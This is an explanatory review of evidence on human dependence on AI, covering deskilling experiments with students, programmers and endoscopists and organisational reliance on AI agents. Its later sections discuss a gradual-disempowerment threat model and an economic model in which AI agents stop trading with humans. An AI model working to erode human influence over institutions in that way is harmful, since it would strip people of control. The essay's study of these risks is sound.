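*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; final journal version 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions. After a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with only their books and notes, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version of the chatbot that had the teachers' solutions and gave hints instead of answers. Everyone then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

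During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI (about 27 marks out of 100 instead of 32). Students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI. Because the comparison group never had AI, the exam gap directly measures dependence. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

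Bastani and colleagues think it more likely that students used the chatbot as a crutch than that its mistakes misled them. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and got only 51% of the practice problems right. Its logical errors, the more common kind, sharply lowered scores on the practice problem concerned but had little effect on the matching exam problem. If students did use the chatbot as a crutch, a more accurate model would not have helped them learn.

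*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked through fractions or reading questions, and some could get the answers from GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more questions, which participants could skip.

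| Experiment | Correct, after using AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying. The rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the remaining participants without AI were stronger. In the second version, the researchers screened people before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

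Participants also had little reason to try hard, since their pay did not depend on correct answers. They took the test minutes after losing a tool that had answered everything, so the results may partly reflect irritation. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. In the second version, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They got 65% of the later questions right, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so existing differences between them may explain the gap, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

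A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, came closer to ordinary work. They had 52 programmers, half of them with an AI assistant, complete two tasks using a code library that was new to them. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some members spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

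How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who handed the whole job to the AI finished fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Those who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six such groups, so each group had only a handful of people.

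Using AI does not always make people less accurate when they later work without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly varied how much it cost people to get AI help with logic puzzles. People who could get help cheaply asked for more of it, yet they later solved puzzles on their own as accurately as people who had never had AI help. They did take longer, averaging 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92.

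The evidence on longer use is observational. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Students started using AI at different times, and those already losing interest in school might have been more likely both to start using it and to do badly in exams.

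### Do experienced professionals lose skills?

The best-known evidence that people come to depend on AI comes from doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

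The Hospitalist reports that once the centres had the AI, they chose at random which procedures would use it, so doctors are unlikely to have saved it for their harder patients. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. It adds that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The Hospitalist also reports that detection rates fell more at centres that had started with higher rates, which could happen if some centres had just had an unusually good three months before the AI arrived.

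Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. This study was not randomised either. The share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm was:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
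|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in the odds of detection between the first period and the last in either group. For the experienced doctors, their estimate was precise enough to rule out a fall as large as the one in Poland. But these doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors found more with it, but they also had well over a year's extra practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

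Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If doctors who switch back and forth look less carefully when the AI is off, their results might recover soon after they stop using it altogether. Hospitals would then have to worry more about outages than about permanent loss of skill.

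*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort, changes in patients or long-term trends. It proposes giving teams an AI checking tool in random order, so that some have had it longer than others, and periodically testing everyone without it. This would measure dependence directly. Randomly assigning extra training to some teams would also show whether practice prevents dependence.

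### Why organisations find it hard to go back

An organisation may come to depend on AI agents more because it has cut staff than because its remaining staff have lost skill. Suppose an insurer once had ten claims adjusters who each settled ten claims a day, and now has five who could each settle eight unaided. Without the agents, the team would settle 60 fewer claims a day than it once did, 50 because it has half the staff and 10 because those who remain are less skilled. A refresher course might restore the 10. To restore the 50, the insurer would have to hire five people, which might be impossible if other insurers had also stopped training adjusters.

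A shortage of that kind would be slow to show up in the data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use mostly show people using skills they already have, while the trials that can measure new skills are too small to show what is happening across an economy. Anthropic's records of Claude Code, for example, show that experts get more out of the agent than novices do, but not whether today's novices are becoming experts.

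Organisations also lose knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced adjuster may know that a certain builder inflates its quotes, and a new colleague can ask her about it. If an agent handles the builder's quotes, that knowledge may be in notes that work only with one supplier's software, or in code that no employee has read. The firm could have the agent document its reasons, but staff who no longer do the work would find it hard to notice errors in the explanation. Techzine reports that the participants who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study fell behind particularly in debugging, the skill a firm would need most if its agents' code failed.

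According to *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), Eric Horvitz and Robert West argued in a 2026 editorial in *Science* that the period in which people can still make sense of AI is getting shorter, and that without sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible, people may come to depend on systems they do not understand. Dependence without understanding is not always a mistake. Surgeons relied on general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing exactly how they worked, but they could see at once whether a patient was unconscious and could stop the anaesthetic. An insurer that could no longer tell whether its agents were settling claims fairly would not know when to stop using them.

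Competition can keep a firm from giving up AI agents even if it still has the staff and records to work without them. Suppose a claims-handling firm spends £30 to settle a claim by hand and £12 with agents, and competition has pushed its fee down to £15. If it alone gave up agents, it would lose £15 on every claim. If all its rivals gave them up too, the fee could rise above £30 again and the firm would survive, but customers would pay more. The same pressure leads firms to stop reviewing what their agents do.

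Organisations can preserve their ability to work without AI agents by having staff practise without them. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots rely less on autopilot, so that they can still fly when it fails. If the claims team worked unaided on one day in 20 and this kept its unaided output at 100 claims a day, it would process 200 fewer claims on each practice day, reducing its total output by about 3%. That is a small loss for the protection it provides, although a rival that skipped the practice would be slightly more productive until its agents failed.

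### A ban, a refusal and some outages

Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023, which gave researchers a rare chance to study what happens when people suddenly lose access to it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports Kreitmeir and Raschky's finding that less experienced programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, produced more and better work during the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the same ban to study 88,022 GitHub users and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. Whichever is right, ChatGPT was only four months old, so hardly anyone could have lost skills or had a colleague replaced because of it. The ban can therefore show what people gained from using ChatGPT, but it provides little evidence about dependence.

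In 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI, although they believed it was speeding them up. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, reports that a follow-up experiment ran into trouble because developers refused to work without AI for the comparison group. METR (2026) is considering shorter, more intense experiments and higher pay to get people to comply. The refusals show that developers value AI, but not how well they would work without it. Since developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed in 2025, they may also misjudge how much they need it.

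Outages are now frequent enough to interrupt a lot of work. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* counts 314,996 user reports of problems with Claude in the first quarter of 2026 on Downdetector, a site that tracks such complaints. ChatGPT drew about 68,000 reports on a single day in December 2025. These figures reflect how many people noticed a fault, but they don't measure how much work was lost. Comparing output during an outage with output on a normal day wouldn't be enough either, because ICTbusiness reports that Claude's faults clustered around surges in demand, when people may have been unusually busy. Many people will also just wait out a short outage, so a firm may not learn how well it can work without AI until an outage lasts for days.

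How much would be lost without AI tools also depends on how output is measured. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that successive AI tools, up to autonomous agents, had raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. If developers lost the tools but kept all their skills, code changes would fall by 64% and projects by 33%. A firm that measured its dependence by code changes would therefore overestimate the loss in projects.

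### Gradual disempowerment

A whole society could become dependent in a more serious way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system setting out to take it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and the consent of most of the population.
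2. AI could do more and more of this work at lower cost, and competition would push each institution to let it.
3. An institution that needs people less has less to lose by ignoring them. A strike, for instance, does no harm to a company without workers.
4. Institutions also influence one another. Companies that profit from AI can press governments for favourable rules, and a public with less economic weight is less able to push back.
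5. People could therefore lose most of their influence, perhaps for good, through a series of steps that each looked reasonable.

In such a society, people would become more dependent on institutions that had less need of them. Liu and colleagues offer their experiments as evidence for this hypothesis, but the connection is loose because the argument does not require anyone to lose a skill. A claims adjuster who is as good as ever would still have no bargaining power if agents did the job for a tenth of the price.

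The first step is plausible. Governments that live on oil revenue provide a rough test because they need less tax from their citizens, and many of them are autocratic. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If AI works like oil in this respect, countries would do better to strengthen their institutions before the revenue arrives than afterwards.

If the second step is right, pay should make up a shrinking share of national income. Employee pay and benefits make up about half of US gross domestic income, a share that peaked around 1970 and has since fallen by several percentage points. A further fall would be consistent with AI replacing workers, but it would not show that AI was the cause, since most of the decline so far came before AI agents existed. The share can also fall if companies gain more power over prices, which may have happened for reasons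 unrelated to AI, or if they buy a lot of equipment, because gross domestic income includes wear and tear on it.

Pay can also rise while its share of national income falls. If national income grew by 10% while the share fell from 51% to 50%, total pay would still grow by about 8%. The evidence would be stronger if the share fell most in the industries that used agents most. Even then, pay measures only how much institutions need people's work, not whether governments still need their consent.

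### An economy that stops trading with people

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which AI agents need no human customers, which counters the obvious reply that companies will always need people with money to spend. In the model, a fixed amount of money circulates among several parties, each of which can be a person, an AI agent or a company. Each party decides once what fraction of its money to spend on its own products and on everyone else's. It cares only about its long-run average benefit, which is the amount of money it ends up holding multiplied by what it gets for each dollar.

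With two parties, this makes trade hard to sustain. Suppose there is $1 in total and B spends all its money on A's products. A gets benefit a from each dollar it spends on its own products and b from each dollar it spends on B's. If A buys nothing from B, A ends up with the whole dollar and gets a. If A buys everything from B, the dollar is split evenly in the long run and A gets b/2. Buying from B is therefore worthwhile for A only if b is at least 2a. Cai and colleagues prove that there is no trade in any equilibrium unless each side can at least double its benefit per dollar by buying from the other.

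They then consider two humans and two far stronger AI agents. They assume that every buyer, human or AI, gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either human. An AI agent that bought from a human could always do better by buying its own products instead, because it would get more for each dollar and also keep the dollar. So the AI agents buy nothing from humans. A human who bought from an AI agent would then never get the money back, and would eventually run out. In every equilibrium, the two groups do not trade, and the AI agents do not benefit the humans.

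Humans in this model never use AI, so they do not depend on it. Real people would probably be less patient. Suppose a dollar buys 2 units of benefit from a human and 10 from an AI agent. Two humans who pass $100 back and forth get 200 units a year between them, indefinitely. If they each spend a tenth of their money on AI, they get 280 units in the first year but have only $90 left for the second. Their total benefit is higher than if they had never bought from AI for the first seven years, and lower from the eighth. People who cared mainly about the next few years would buy from AI and become poorer. Cai and colleagues plan to study a version in which near-term benefits count for more.

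The assumption that AI is better value for every buyer is just as important, and it leaves no room for prices to adjust. In the example, a human who cut their price to less than a fifth of its original level would become better value than the AI agent. AI agents might then buy from humans even if they could do the work better themselves, because they could earn more by spending their time on other work. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is the usual reason for expecting more and less productive parties to trade. It does not guarantee that people could live on what they earned, especially if AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity, which the model leaves out.

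The model also requires AI agents to hold and spend their own money, which few, if any, do today. When someone pays for AI now, the money goes to a company, and much of it returns to people as wages, dividends and taxes. But a party in the model can be a company, so the stronger side could equally be AI firms and their owners. On that reading, the result is a warning for people who own no part of those firms.

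### Ownership, votes and deliberate limits

Wider ownership is therefore one of the main replies to gradual disempowerment. If pay fell from half of national income to a quarter, a public fund could replace the average loss by receiving a third of the remaining three quarters and sharing it out equally. The fund would protect people's incomes better than their influence. People living on its payments would rely on the government to keep paying and, unlike workers, would have no labour to withhold.

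Voting gives people influence that does not depend on their work. Pensioners produce little that governments need, yet politicians court them because they vote. This is good evidence against the idea that institutions serve only those they need. But pensioners live in countries that still need everyone else, and election results take effect because officials, police officers and soldiers accept them. Today, a leader who lost an election would need many of those people to cooperate in order to stay in power. If AI agents did those jobs and followed the leader's orders, votes might matter much less.

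Narayanan argues that keeping AI a tool will take policy and hard work. A blanket restriction on AI labour would be expensive for any country that adopted it alone. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) simulated societies with different amounts of governance and found that both too little and too much led to bad outcomes. The simulations use equations that Chakraborty chose, so they illustrate the trade-off but cannot show how much governance is right.

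A country could instead reserve a few kinds of work for people, such as judging cases, policing and counting votes. This would do little harm to trade, since having human judges does not make a country's exports less competitive. The armed forces may be where a leader's need for human cooperation matters most, but they are harder to reserve for people, because a country that relied on human soldiers while its rivals switched to machines might lose a war.
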